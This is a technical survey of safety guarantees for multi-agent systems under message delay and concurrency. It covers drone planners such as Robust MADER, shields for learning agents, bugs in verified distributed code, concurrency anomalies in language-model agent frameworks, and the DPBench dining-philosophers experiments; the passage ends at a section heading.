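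A robot can also avoid relying on the others' shares by preparing for the worst velocity each neighbor might choose. It still needs to know where its neighbors are, but they no longer have to enforce their constraints at the same time. Preparing for the worst makes robots so cautious that they often freeze. When Kim and colleagues tested two versions of such a method with 20 robots, fewer than 5 percent reached their goals within the time limit, compared with about 95 percent under the method that shares responsibility.

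## Simulations and flights with delayed messages

*Robust MADER* extends *MADER*'s guarantee to cases where messages arrive late, up to a known maximum delay. It also tests how often planners fail with and without this protection, first in simulation and then on drones with real radios.

### Announcing a plan before committing to it

In Robust MADER, a drone announces a new trajectory while it is still following the old one. It plans in five steps:

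1. It computes a new trajectory that avoids all those it has received from the other drones.
2. It checks the result against trajectories that arrived during the computation, and starts again if there is a conflict.
3. It broadcasts the new trajectory as a candidate.
4. For a fixed period, called the delay check, it repeatedly tests the candidate against everything that arrives.
5. If it finds a conflict, it drops the candidate immediately and keeps its old trajectory. Otherwise it commits to the candidate when the period ends. In both cases it broadcasts its decision.

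Until the decision arrives, the other drones must avoid both the old trajectory and the candidate.

The delay check must last at least as long as the longest message delay. In the following example, messages take 50 milliseconds and the delay check lasts 60.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | A broadcasts its candidate |
| 20 ms | B broadcasts a conflicting candidate |
| 50 ms | A's candidate reaches B, which drops its own |
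| 60 ms | A's delay check ends and A commits |
| 70 ms | B's candidate reaches A |

B's candidate arrives too late for A to consider, but B has already dropped it. The drone that announces second always receives the first drone's candidate before its own delay check ends. If both announce at the same moment, both detect the conflict and drop their candidates. Ties are therefore harmless, whereas *MADER*'s proof relies on the assumption that they never happen.

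The published proof covers two drones, A and B, at a time, since a group is free of collisions if every pair is. A may announce its candidate during B's optimization, check or delay check. The message may reach B during any of these stages or after B's delay check, which gives twelve cases. B finds the conflict in nine. Two others cannot occur, because the message would have to be in transit for longer than B's delay check. In the last case, A announces during B's delay check and the message arrives after it. B commits without knowing about A's candidate, but B announced first, so A finds the conflict instead.

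A message that arrives during one of the repeated tests waits in a queue until that test ends. The delay check should therefore last longer than the longest delay by at least the length of one test. The guarantee assumes that delays are bounded, so it doesn't cover lost messages. It also doesn't ensure progress, because two drones could keep dropping their candidates.

### A hundred simulations at each delay

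In the main benchmark, ten simulated drones started on a circle with a radius of 10 meters and flew to the opposite side at up to 10 meters per second. The researchers delayed every message by a fixed amount and ran 100 simulations of each planner at each delay. They set Robust MADER's delay check to last 75 milliseconds longer than the added delay. The table gives the percentage of runs without a collision.

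| Planner | 0 ms | 50 ms | 100 ms | 200 ms | 300 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust MADER | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| EDG-Team | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| MADER | 95 | 92 | 87 | 72 | 70 |
| EGO-Swarm | 34 | 27 | 27 | 48 | 29 |

MADER fails more often as the delay grows, as one would expect from its proof. It fails in five runs even without added delay because the simulation computer takes time to deliver messages.

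The results for the other two planners are less informative about delay. EGO-Swarm, whose drones broadcast their trajectories at regular intervals, collided in two thirds of the runs without added delay and did best with a delay of 200 milliseconds. Most of its failures must therefore have another cause, although the paper attributes a steady increase in collisions to delay for this planner too. EDG-Team, which switches to joint, centralized planning when drones crowd together, failed once in 100 runs, which is not enough to distinguish it from Robust MADER.

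The exact rates also depend heavily on the setup. In an earlier conference version of *Robust MADER*, MADER had collisions in 15, 38 and 42 percent of runs at added delays of 0, 50 and 100 milliseconds. In the later benchmark, the rates were 5, 8 and 13 percent. The later paper calls the differences slight and suggests that parameter tuning, improved code and chance explain them. In both versions, MADER collided more often as the delay increased, but neither version gives a failure rate that would apply to another system.

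Robust MADER's protection increases travel time. The conference version tested it with a full delay check, which was longer than any delay in the simulation, and with a short one, which covered only about three quarters of the delays. The table gives average travel times.

| Added delay | MADER | Robust MADER, short check | Robust MADER, full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 6.28 s | 6.80 s | 7.28 s |
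| 50 ms | 6.25 s | 6.87 s | 7.95 s |
| 100 ms | 6.26 s | 7.30 s | 10.35 s |

With a message delay of 100 milliseconds, the full check lasted 200 milliseconds and the short one 105. Lengthening the check raised travel time by 42 percent and the average number of stops from 0.09 to 1.75. Robust MADER had no collisions with either setting, but the proof covers only the full check.

The later paper reports a similar trade-off in simulations with ten moving obstacles and a 50-millisecond delay. MADER avoided collisions in 99 of 100 runs and Robust MADER in all 100, which is not a meaningful difference. But Robust MADER took 15.8 seconds on average to cover almost the same distance MADER covered in 10.5.

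Robust MADER also deadlocked in two of the 500 benchmark runs, while the three competing planners never did. A variant without the check in step 2 deadlocked in ten. The proof doesn't depend on that check, but without it drones announce more candidates that they later have to drop.

### Flights on a real network

The team then made 22 flights with groups of two to six drones. In ten flights, five with MADER and five with Robust MADER, the drones sent messages through a central router. In the other twelve, all with Robust MADER, they communicated directly over a mesh network, and seven of these flights also included moving obstacles. A motion-capture system helped the drones determine their positions, so the flights mainly tested how the planners handled late messages, not poor localization.

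On the router network, a separate safety mechanism detected seven potential collisions during the MADER flights and none during the Robust MADER flights. Robust MADER again slowed the drones down. Its reported stopping time averaged 9.7 seconds per flight, compared with 2.5 seconds for MADER, in flights of about a minute.

In one case, two drones announced conflicting candidates 10 milliseconds apart, each before receiving the other's. Both found the conflict during their delay checks and kept their old trajectories.

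Delays on the mesh network averaged 49.8 milliseconds and reached 483. The delay check lasted only 50 milliseconds in every flight, so the longest delay was almost ten times as long as the check. A drone flying at 5.8 meters per second, the highest speed in the experiments, travels 2.8 meters in 483 milliseconds. *Robust MADER* acknowledges that its safety condition failed about 25 percent of the time and that it could not guarantee safety in those cases. But the proof requires every message to meet the delay bound, so it did not apply to the mesh flights as a whole, even though most messages arrived in time.

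There were still no collisions. One reason is that a conflict goes undetected only if both drones miss it. When two drones announce conflicting candidates at the same moment and either message arrives within 50 milliseconds, the drone that receives it drops its own candidate, which resolves the conflict. If a quarter of messages take longer and their delays are independent, both are late only one time in sixteen. However, congestion could delay both messages, which would make such failures more common.

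A hardware fault created another situation that the proof does not cover. In the three mesh flights in which six drones swapped places, one drone could receive trajectories but not send its own. It avoided the other drones, which could not avoid it without knowing its trajectory. One of them could have committed to a path that crossed the faulty drone's trajectory without either drone detecting the conflict first.

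A delay check of 500 milliseconds would have covered every delay the team measured. But the simulations suggest that a check that long would slow the drones considerably, and a later message could still be delayed by more than 500 milliseconds.

### Repairs that adapt to late messages

Drones can wait until messages arrive instead of waiting for a fixed period. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Planning for Multirotors* (Toumieh, 2023) uses lock-step rounds that start every 100 milliseconds on synchronized clocks. A drone skips a round if it lacks a new trajectory from a neighbor, or if it estimates that a neighbor has not yet received the drone's own latest trajectory. Meanwhile, it follows its existing trajectory, which ends at a standstill.

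Toumieh's planner had no collisions and no stops in 100 simulations at each of three delays. Its average flight time rose only from 6.8 seconds without added delay to 7.1 seconds with a 100-millisecond delay. Both times are shorter than the 10.35 seconds for Robust MADER, but that figure came from a different computer and a simulation with cube-shaped drones, which were slightly larger than the spheres in Toumieh's simulations.

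Longer delays worsen performance in jumps. In further simulations with eight drones and static obstacles, delays of 0 and 50 milliseconds gave almost identical results, as did delays of 100 and 150. This is because a delay matters only if the message misses the next round, and even a narrow miss sets it back a whole round.

The method assumes that messages take equally long in both directions, because a drone uses the delay of incoming messages to estimate when its own have arrived. On a network with occasional long delays, like the mesh in the Robust MADER flights, this estimate could be wrong. The acknowledgments that Bekris and colleagues use would make the estimate unnecessary.

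*DREAM* by Şenbaşlar and Sukhatme, which keeps old separating planes in force, does not need such an estimate either. Both robots in a pair compute their planes by the same procedure, so if they use the same positions, they get the same plane without exchanging it. They compute new planes as they move, and each robot's plan must respect all the planes since some cutoff time. After planning, a robot broadcasts its identity and the time it started planning. Teammates that receive this message move their cutoff forward to that time.

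Suppose A starts planning at 3 seconds and its plan respects all the planes from 1 to 3 seconds. B can discard the planes from before 3 seconds if it receives A's message, but keeps them if the message is late or lost. Either way, B's next plan respects the plane from 3 seconds, as A's does, so the two plans stay on opposite sides of it.

If no messages ever arrive, both robots must respect every plane since the start. They could then never swap places, because each would have to stay on its original side of the first plane. The method replaces an assumption about messages with the assumption that both robots use the same positions, observed at the same moments, though they don't need to plan at the same time. A 2022 predecessor by the same researchers introduced the planes, and its published tests used at most four simulated robots.

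Robots can also give a neighbor more room the longer they go without hearing from it. Book and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Pursuit with Preemptive Communication via Reachability-Based Control Barrier Functions*, use this idea for robots that chase moving targets. If a neighbor's last message is τ seconds old, a robot assumes that the neighbor has continued at its last known velocity. The actual position can differ from this prediction by at most

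r(τ) = ½uτ²,

where u is the neighbor's maximum acceleration. The robot draws a sphere of this radius around the predicted position and stays at least the minimum safe distance outside it. A control barrier function, which limits how fast the robot may approach, enforces this rule. With the values in the simulations, a maximum acceleration of 1.5 meters per second squared and a safe distance of 0.5 meters, the required clearance grows quickly.

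| Age of last message | Radius of sphere | Required distance from predicted position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 0.5 m |
| 1 s | 0.75 m | 1.25 m |
| 2 s | 3 m | 3.5 m |
| 5 s | 18.75 m | 19.25 m |

The robots stay far enough apart because the neighbor is somewhere in the sphere and the robot is at least the safe distance outside it. The theorem assumes that the robot always has a control that satisfies all its constraints, though large spheres may leave it none. It also assumes that robots are not approaching each other too fast whenever a new message arrives.

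To keep the spheres small, a robot sends its state when it estimates that a neighbor needs the update, or after five seconds at the latest. The estimate depends on the size of the sphere, the distance between the robots, and their relative motion. Under the published settings, two robots that are not approaching each other would exchange updates about every 2 seconds when 6 meters apart, every 0.8 seconds when 2 meters apart, and at every 0.1-second time step when closer than about 1.2 meters.

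Book and Bradley ran 100 simulations in each of three scenarios, with 8 to 16 pursuers. They report that their method sent 77.5 percent fewer messages than methods that send updates at fixed intervals or after a large enough change in the sender's state. It had no collisions and lost almost no time. The competing methods also had no collisions because they used the same safety controller, so the experiment shows a reduction in messages, not an improvement in safety.

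The simulated network was ideal. A late message would not invalidate the sphere, as long as the receiver measured the message's age from when it was sent. But the sender assumes that its last message arrived, so if that message was lost, the sender underestimates how large its neighbor's sphere has become and may wait too long before sending another.

### Recent tests with delay

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested much longer delays in *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance*, simulating 150 drones with delays of 1, 3 and 5 seconds. As the delay rose from 1 to 5 seconds, the share of drones that arrived without a collision fell from about 96 percent to just above 92 percent in two scenarios, one with drones converging on a point and one with two groups meeting head-on.

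Zhong and colleagues describe this decline as graceful, but at 92 percent, about 12 of the 150 drones collided or failed to arrive. The drones also flew at no more than 3 meters per second and had a long way to fly before they met. In a third scenario, drones on two circles flew directly toward each other and had less time to react. All of them arrived safely when messages were not delayed, but the success rate dropped noticeably at the longer delays. The effect of a delay therefore depends on how far the drones move during it and how much room they have.

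*Learning Multi-Agent Local Collision-Avoidance for Collaborative Carrying tasks with Coupled Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) uses this relationship to set a speed limit for walking robots that carry an object together. Sending sensor data to a central computer takes 25 milliseconds on average, the computer's control cycle adds 50, and sending commands back takes another 25. With a safety distance of 10 centimeters, this total delay of 100 milliseconds allows a speed of 1 meter per second. The researchers lowered the limit to 0.8 meters per second to allow for occasional longer delays. At that speed, the safety distance covers delays of up to 125 milliseconds. If a message took 483 milliseconds, as one did in the Robust MADER flights, a robot could travel 39 centimeters before it responded.

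Delay can also disrupt the planning itself. *Delay-Aware Distributed Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (Tajbakhsh, Saravanos and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that exchange proposed trajectories and adjust them until they agree. The algorithm penalizes disagreement, and the penalty builds up over time. If a neighbor has already adjusted its proposal but the update is late, the algorithm keeps increasing the penalty for disagreement with the old proposal. Giving older messages less weight improved success rates in simulation.

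### How much a clean record can show

*R3R* by Vielmetti and colleagues reports simulations of nine scenarios with 8 to 128 vehicles, but no tests with delayed messages. No two vehicles came too close in the simulations, and the only failures were of liveness. In the largest scenario, 3 percent of vehicles did not reach their goals because a group of them deadlocked. These results support the theorem under its assumption of instantaneous communication. If the simulator also updated its vehicles one after another, as many such programs do, it would have satisfied the ban on simultaneous updates automatically.

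The number of runs also limits how low a failure rate a test can establish. Vielmetti and colleagues ran each scenario five times. If a system fails in a fraction p of runs, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 3 percent and n = 100, this is about 5 percent, so at the usual 95 percent confidence level, 100 clean runs cannot rule out a failure rate just under 3 percent.

| Clean record | Runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
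|---|---|---|
| R3R, one scenario | 5 | 45% |
| Robust MADER, all flights | 17 | 16% |
| R3R, all scenarios | 45 | 6.4% |
| Robust MADER, simulations at one delay | 100 | 3.0% |
| Robust MADER, simulations at all five delays | 500 | 0.6% |

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. A run with 128 vehicles contains many encounters, so it provides more evidence than a run with two. But those encounters share the same software and network conditions, so they don't count as independent tests.

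The calculation also applies only to conditions like those in the test. The Robust MADER simulations added the same delay to every message, while the longest delay on the mesh network was almost ten times the average. More simulations with a constant delay would not show how often such long delays cause collisions.

Long tests have the same limitation. *RVC-NMPC* (Krátký, Pěnička and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that needs only the current positions and velocities of other drones and updates its commands 100 times a second. It compensates for late data by using the other drones' last known velocities to predict where they are now. The method has no safety proof, but ten simulated drones flew for three hours at up to 25 meters per second without a collision. If collisions occur independently at a constant rate, this result is still compatible with an average of one per hour.

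## Formal models and verified code for groups of agents

Software can check each step of a safety proof, explore every state of a small model, or calculate in advance which actions are safe. The safety guarantee still depends on how the model represents time and how closely the running program matches the model.

### Shields for agents that learn

Reinforcement learning trains agents by trial and error, so it can't guarantee that they avoid dangerous actions. A shield is a component that permits an action only if the agent can still keep a given safety property true forever afterwards. Designers compute the shield in advance from that property and a model of the environment.

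The computation needed for a shield grows exponentially with the number of variables, which makes a joint shield for a large group impractical. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, compute a separate shield for each agent instead. In one of their examples, each car in a line observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. Once a second it brakes, holds its speed or accelerates, and the gap must stay between 0 and 200 meters.

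Separate shields cannot guarantee safety without assumptions about the other cars, because no car can stop the one behind from hitting it. Brorholt and colleagues therefore compute each car's shield under the assumption that the cars behind it keep their own guarantees. The rearmost car's shield needs no such assumption, so the reasoning is not circular. For three cars and a maximum gap of 50 meters, a joint shield took 78 minutes to compute, compared with 3 seconds for separate shields.

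The cars exchange no messages, so message delays cannot affect them. But the proof assumes lock-step rounds. In the model, each step combines one action from every agent into a joint action (a₁, …, aₙ), which takes the whole system from a state s to the next state. The combined shields permit a joint action if

aᵢ ∈ ∇ᵢ(prjᵢ(s)) for every agent i,

where prjᵢ(s) is the part of s that agent i observes and ∇ᵢ is its shield. Every permission refers to the same state s. Each shield allows for what the other agents may do during the step, but not for anything they do between its agent's observation and the start of the step.

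A permitted action can therefore become unsafe if a neighbor's move takes effect first. The following example uses the speeds and accelerations from the car model, in which cars can change speed by up to 2 meters per second each second and reverse at up to 10 meters per second. For simplicity, it treats acceleration as constant within each second.

| Time | Rear car's speed | Front car's speed | Gap | Actions the rear car's shield permits |
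|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 m/s | 10 m/s | 20.5 m | Brake or hold speed |
| 1 s | 10 m/s | 8 m/s | 19.5 m | Brake |
| 2 s | 10 m/s | 6 m/s | 16.5 m | None is safe |

In lock-step, the rear car observes the new gap after 1 second and brakes, which keeps it safe whatever the front car does. If the rear car's commands take a second to arrive, the command to hold speed that the shield permitted at 0 seconds takes effect at 1 second. By 2 seconds, even full braking cannot prevent a crash if the front car keeps braking and then reverses.

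A designer could compute the shield for a larger state that includes the commands still on their way. This would replace lock-step rounds with bounded delay, but it would add variables, and the number of variables is what makes shields hard to compute.

Some divisions of responsibility avoid the problem. Brorholt and colleagues give an example with two agents that each start at 0 and may move to 1. The only forbidden state is both at 1. If each agent must allow for the other being at 1, neither may ever move. But if the designers require agent 1 to stay at 0, agent 2 can move at any time. As with a budget split in advance, this is safe under any schedule because neither agent's permission depends on what the other has just done.

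### Strategic logic without a global clock

Jamroga and colleagues identified a global clock in logics of strategic ability. This clock makes outcomes easy to define, because the current state and one action from each agent determine what can happen next. Without it, the modeler must also specify who can move next and what happens if nobody can. Jamroga and colleagues give the example of factory robots, which often have no common clock and whose exact relative timing rarely matters.

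In one asynchronous model, agents carry out private events one at a time, in any order. A shared event occurs only if all its participants choose it. The first version of the model's semantics considered only infinite runs, which led to paradoxes.

Jamroga and colleagues illustrate a flaw in the semantics with three people organizing a conference. The steering chair can either cancel it or open it together with the general chair. Once it is open, the general chair and the organizing chair must jointly choose whether to hold it on site or online. Suppose the general chair insists on holding it on site and the organizing chair insists on holding it online. If the steering chair opens the conference, neither shared event can then occur, so the run halts. The semantics excluded this run because it was finite, leaving only the run in which the conference is cancelled. The formula "the general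 and organizing chairs can ensure that the conference never opens" therefore counted as true, even though they cannot prevent the opening.

The researchers fixed this by adding a silent step that repeats whenever the agents' choices block each other. The halted run becomes an infinite run in which the conference stays open and nothing else happens. Because this run now counts, the false safety claim fails.

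This fix makes liveness hard to establish, because opponents can often block the system by refusing to cooperate. Jamroga and colleagues therefore offer an additional assumption that opponents must act if they can. Under this assumption, the steering and general chairs can force an on-site conference by leaving the organizing chair no alternative. The organizing chair can also prevent one, because in that claim the other two chairs are the opponents who must act. The two results are consistent, though they may look contradictory to a reader who sees only the formulas.

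Another problem is that the original model made a voting machine choose which event to take part in, so under the new assumption the machine could force a voter to choose a particular candidate. Jamroga and colleagues let designers specify that the machine accepts any of several events and that the voter decides which one occurs.

The asynchronous semantics removes the clock but still treats each shared event as an atomic step. If sending and receiving a message are one shared event, the message cannot be delayed. A designer has to model sending and receiving as separate events to represent delay.

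### Bugs around verified code

A proof about a protocol does not rule out mistakes in the program that implements it, so some researchers write programs together with machine-checked proofs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data on several servers, and found 16 bugs.

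| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashes if a request arrives in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool accepts incorrect programs after an interruption |
| Specification | 2 | A duplicated packet can break the promise that each request takes effect exactly once |

None of the bugs was in the protocols, although the researchers searched for protocol bugs for more than eight months. Mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs. Verification therefore seems to work well for the parts it covers, though three research prototypes are a small sample.

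Seven of the 16 bugs involve the timing or delivery of messages. Duplicated packets trigger two of them, a lost packet triggers one, servers that have fallen behind trigger three, and a request that arrives in pieces triggers one. The last bug occurs because Verdi's shim layer treated reading a request as one atomic step, when a single call to the operating system may return just part of the request.

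Chapar is designed to ensure that a client who sees the effect of an event can also see its cause. Its algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers communicated over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. In the researchers' test, one client changes a value from "NA" to "Request", and another reads it and writes "Reply" elsewhere. A server then receives a duplicate of the "NA" packet and applies it again, so a third client sees the reply but not the request. Similarly, a late duplicate of a message granting a permission could restore that permission after a controller has withdrawn it.

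### Chord's invariants

Chord, a widely cited protocol from 2001, lets computers store data together without a central server. The computers form a ring in which each one points to the next, and they repair the ring as members join or fail. The original papers claimed "provable correctness", meaning that the ring eventually returns to normal once members stop joining and failing. This is a liveness property, and the argument for it relied on invariants.

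In *Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord* (2012), Zave tested Chord's seven claimed invariants with Alloy, a tool that automatically searches all cases of a small model. None of them always holds in the original version of Chord. One counterexample starts with a ring of two members, 25 and 60. Each member keeps a pointer to the next member and a backup pointer to the member after that, so in a ring of two, each backup pointer points to its owner.

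| Event | 25 points to | 25's backup | 60 points to | 60's backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 25 | 25 | 60 |
| Members 31 and 19 join | 31 | 25 | 19 | 60 |
| Both new members fail and the old ones use their backups | 25 | 25 | 60 | 60 |

The new members fail before 25 and 60 have refreshed their backups. Each old member then points to itself, which splits the ring in two, and the protocol can never reunite it. Zave's model assumes reliable communication and perfect detection of failed members, as the original papers do. It also lets each event change the state of at most one member. Chord fails even under these favorable timing assumptions because its designers overlooked a possible order of events.

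Zave (2016), in *Reasoning about Identifier Spaces*, gives a corrected version with two proofs, one by hand for networks of any size and one with Alloy for small networks. The protocol's steps must behave as if atomic. In each step, a member reads the state of at most one other member and changes only its own. Since a real query takes time, a member waiting for an answer must not answer queries about its own state. It sends "response pending" messages instead, so that others do not assume it has failed. The proof has to rule out deadlock among waiting members.

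The corrected version also assumes bounded delay, because members presume that anyone who does not answer within a fixed time is dead. If a live member answers late, its neighbor removes that member from its list, and the proof excludes this case.

Critics replied that programmers had already fixed the flaws or that the flaws rarely cause trouble. Zave points out that some published implementations still contain them. In a review printed with the 2012 paper, David Wetherall notes that working systems may have other ways to repair a broken ring, so the practical effect of the flaws is unclear.

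### Language models that generate between reading and writing

Language-model agents leave a particularly long gap between observing and acting. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*, models each operation as three phases. An agent reads shared values and the list of available tools, generates its output, and then commits all its changes to the shared store in one atomic step. Generation can take seconds or minutes, and Khan's model sets no limit on it. Only the commit is atomic, so other agents can act between an agent's read and its commit.

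Khan defines four main ways in which this can go wrong.

| Anomaly | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | A value changes between an agent's read and its commit | An agent books a flight for June 14 after the trip has moved to June 21 |
| Phantom tool | A tool disappears after an agent has planned to use it | An agent calls a payment tool that no longer exists |
| Causal cascade | An operation stands although the system has undone one it relied on | A hotel booking remains after the system cancels the travel plan |
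| Tool-effect reordering | Effects occur in a different order from the agent's calls | A website opens before its database exists |

Formally, stale generation requires operations i and j by different agents and a value that i reads and j writes, such that

read timeᵢ < write timeⱼ < write timeᵢ,

and the value i read differs from the one j wrote. The overdraft in the budget example fits this definition. An accurate snapshot at the time of reading does not help, because the values must also stay the same until the commit.

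Khan studies two prevention methods. With locking, an agent reserves the values before it reads them. With snapshot isolation, the agent works from a snapshot, and the store rejects its commit if the values have changed. The usual form of snapshot isolation skips this check for operations that write nothing, but a stricter form, serializable snapshot isolation, includes them.

### What the proofs cover

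A model checker found an example of each anomaly in small models with at most two agents. Khan then used Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, to check 274 proof obligations, some about abstract models and others about executable code. Khan also ran programs with language models, but the strongest proofs did not always cover those programs.

| Method | Proved of a model | Proved of executable code | Tried with language models |
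|---|---|---|---|
| Locking against stale generation | Yes | The check for conflicting locks | Yes |
| Serializable snapshot isolation against stale generation | Yes | The check before a commit | The pilot used the usual form instead |
| Undoing dependent operations against causal cascades | Yes | A complete small program | A separate program with the same rules, on replayed sessions |
| Ordering effects against reordering | Yes | A complete small program | Real sequences of calls with simulated effects |
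| Fixing the tool's definition in advance against phantom tools | Yes | A complete small program | No |

Further proofs show that the program's operations for locking and snapshot isolation correspond to those of the model. These proofs assume that the store handles one operation at a time. The program uses a lock to ensure this, and Khan assumes that the lock works correctly. A separate check of the locking protocol found no lost updates with two to four simultaneous operations. The proof for the usual form of snapshot isolation holds only if every operation writes something.

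Khan also verified programs that detect the anomalies in records of past runs. Three of them report an anomaly exactly when its definition holds. The detector for causal cascades looks for values that no recorded operation wrote, so it can also wrongly flag a value that was there from the start.

Khan's framework assumes that a language model always gives the same output for the same input, but real models often don't. The proofs don't need this assumption, because they concern the reads and writes that actually occurred. The assumption does affect how to interpret a detection, since an agent might have produced the same result with the newer value.

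To measure this, Khan gave agents the newer value and compared their decisions. In a controlled task, the decision changed in 150 of 200 cases. In the pilot, it changed in all 43 cases for an agent that reviewed a document, 18 of 33 for one that resolved support tickets, and none of 100 for one whose writing did not depend on what it had read. In every pilot case, the agent had read a value before anyone had written it, so these results provide little evidence about replacing one existing value with another.

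### What the pilot found

The pilot used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on three tasks. Khan ran 100 sessions for each combination of task and method. The table gives the percentage of sessions with stale generation.

| Task | No protection | Snapshot isolation | Locking |
|---|---|---|---|
| An editor and a reviewer work on one document | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A planner finishes before an executor starts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
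| Three agents process a support ticket | 33 | 3 | 0 |

The tasks largely determine these rates. In the editing task, for example, both agents have to read the document before either writes. The remaining 3 percent under snapshot isolation came from an agent that read an old ticket and relayed its decision without writing anything, so the store never checked its read.

Both methods preserved safety in the editing task, as the zeros in that row show, but they also discarded work by rejecting all of the reviewer's changes in every session.

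Stale generation also depends on whether agents share data they can change. In six further scenarios based on public examples, it occurred in 90 of 100 sessions with a shared workspace and in none of 500 without one. It was also absent from 600 recorded runs of existing agent systems, but few of those had agents reading and changing the same data. Khan's software could not read the formats of another 642 runs in that collection.

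Locking cost more when several agents had to wait for one another. In the support-ticket task, it raised the average cost of tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, from 0.32 to 0.52 cents per session with GPT-4o and from 1.24 to 2.77 cents with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the other two tasks, the cost rose little or not at all.

Snapshot isolation did not detectably change average cost in any task, though a more sensitive comparison of matched sessions showed an increase of about 8 percent in the planning task. Khan calls this method serializable in the cost analysis, but that analysis repeats the pilot, which used the weaker form. The figures therefore do not establish the cost of the version with the unconditional proof.

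The overhead also depends on how often agents conflict. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o-mini, snapshot isolation increased token use by about 1.08 percent for every 1 percent of commits that the store rejected, because agents had to generate the rejected work again. If the store rejects a quarter of commits, agents use about 27 percent more tokens. Locking hardly changed token use, but it made agents wait.

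To test the protection against causal cascades, Khan had one agent write a plan, another carry it out and a supervisor decide whether to retract it. Across 600 sessions with three models, supervisors retracted 120 plans. The protection's rules automatically undo any result that depends on a retracted plan, and they did so every time, whereas all such results remained without protection. The experiment therefore mainly shows that the program follows its rules. It also shows a drawback, since the rules undid a fifth of the results.

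### Failures in existing agent software

Khan found tool-effect reordering in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. LangGraph starts all the tool calls from one model response at the same time, so the fastest takes effect first. GPT-4o-mini issued five calls in the right order, from creating a database to opening it to live traffic, but with simulated delays the traffic could start before the database existed. The calls took effect out of order in 22 of 30 responses. The conversation record still listed the results in the original order, so a developer reading it would not notice the problem. Running the calls one at a time prevented the reordering.

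Khan also reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. Users had reported that a to-do list was visible during a run but disappeared at the end. A later step sent an update with an empty to-do field, and LangGraph's default rule let the latest write replace the existing list. In Khan's reproduction, two to-do items disappeared under this rule but survived with deer-flow's proposed fix, a function that merges updates. However, the fix conflicted with another component that defined the same field differently.

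The machine-checked proof for this case covers a model of LangGraph's update rule, not the code of LangGraph or deer-flow. It shows that no contribution is lost if the rule appends every update to the existing value. In the counterexample for the default rule, the writes occur in successive rounds, so an update can wrongly replace earlier work even when no writes overlap. Turn-taking would therefore not have protected the to-do list.

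Khan tested Letta, a platform that lets agents share memory, by asking four agents to add their next step to the same plan at the same time. Over six trials, later writes erased 18 of the 24 additions. Letta gives agents the current text each time they generate, so Khan does not classify this as stale generation. The additions were still lost because reading the plan and writing it back were not one atomic step.

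## Experiments on language-model agents acting at once or in turn

Khan compared ways of protecting language-model agents whose steps overlap. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) instead keeps the agents and the task the same and changes only the schedule. The task is the dining philosophers problem, a puzzle about shared resources that Dijkstra introduced in 1965.

In the dining philosophers puzzle, philosophers sit around a circular table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and a philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, each waits for the fork on their right, which a neighbor holds. Since no one puts a fork down, nobody can eat and the group is deadlocked.

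### One task under two schedules

In DPBench, copies of one language model play all the philosophers. On each move, a philosopher takes the left fork, takes the right fork, releases any forks it holds, or waits. It can see whether its own two forks are free, but not the rest of the table. After a meal it returns both forks and is immediately hungry again. An episode lasts at most 30 timesteps.

When the philosophers act at once, they move together in rounds. If two reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered philosopher gets it. When they act in turn, each sees the results of earlier moves before choosing.

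Turn-taking doesn't rule out deadlock, because a turn covers only one move, not a whole meal. Four philosophers could each take their left fork in turn, and the fifth would then cause deadlock by taking the last one. But the fifth can see that its other fork is gone, which gives it a reason to wait. If each philosopher picked up both forks in a single atomic step, none would ever hold just one, and deadlock would be impossible.

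The table gives the share of episodes that ended in deadlock for groups of five without messages, with 95 percent confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Player | Episodes per schedule | All at once | In turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% (74–97) | 0% (0–11) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% (59–88) | 0% (0–11) |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% (48–86) | 25% (11–47) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% (34–74) | 60% (39–78) |
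| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% (11–47) | 0% (0–16) |
| Random moves | 30 | 13% (5–30) | 0% (0–11) |

For Gemini and Llama, the difference between the schedules is far too large to be due to chance. The evidence for GPT-5.2 is weaker because its intervals overlap. Players that moved at random deadlocked less often than any of the models, although the gap with GPT-5.2 could be due to chance.

Claude and Grok are exceptions because they often waited when acting in turn. In Claude's deadlocked episodes, about 36 percent of moves were waits, compared with 11 percent in Gemini's successful ones. In the Claude episodes that ran out of time, no philosopher ever held two forks and none released the fork it had. Hasan and BusiReddyGari count such episodes as deadlocks because nobody was making progress, even though there was no full circle of philosophers waiting for each other.

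They may not have applied this rule in the same way to every player. Random players acting in turn ate only about 1.4 meals per episode as a group, so some of their 30 episodes probably had no meals, yet none counted as a deadlock. Claude's two rates may therefore measure different kinds of failure.

The two conditions may also differ in how many moves each philosopher gets. When the philosophers act in turn, apparently only one moves per timestep, so each gets six moves per episode instead of 30, and the group has fewer chances to deadlock. This probably does not explain the results for Gemini, since a group can deadlock as soon as each philosopher has made one move.

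### Why copies of a model choose the same fork

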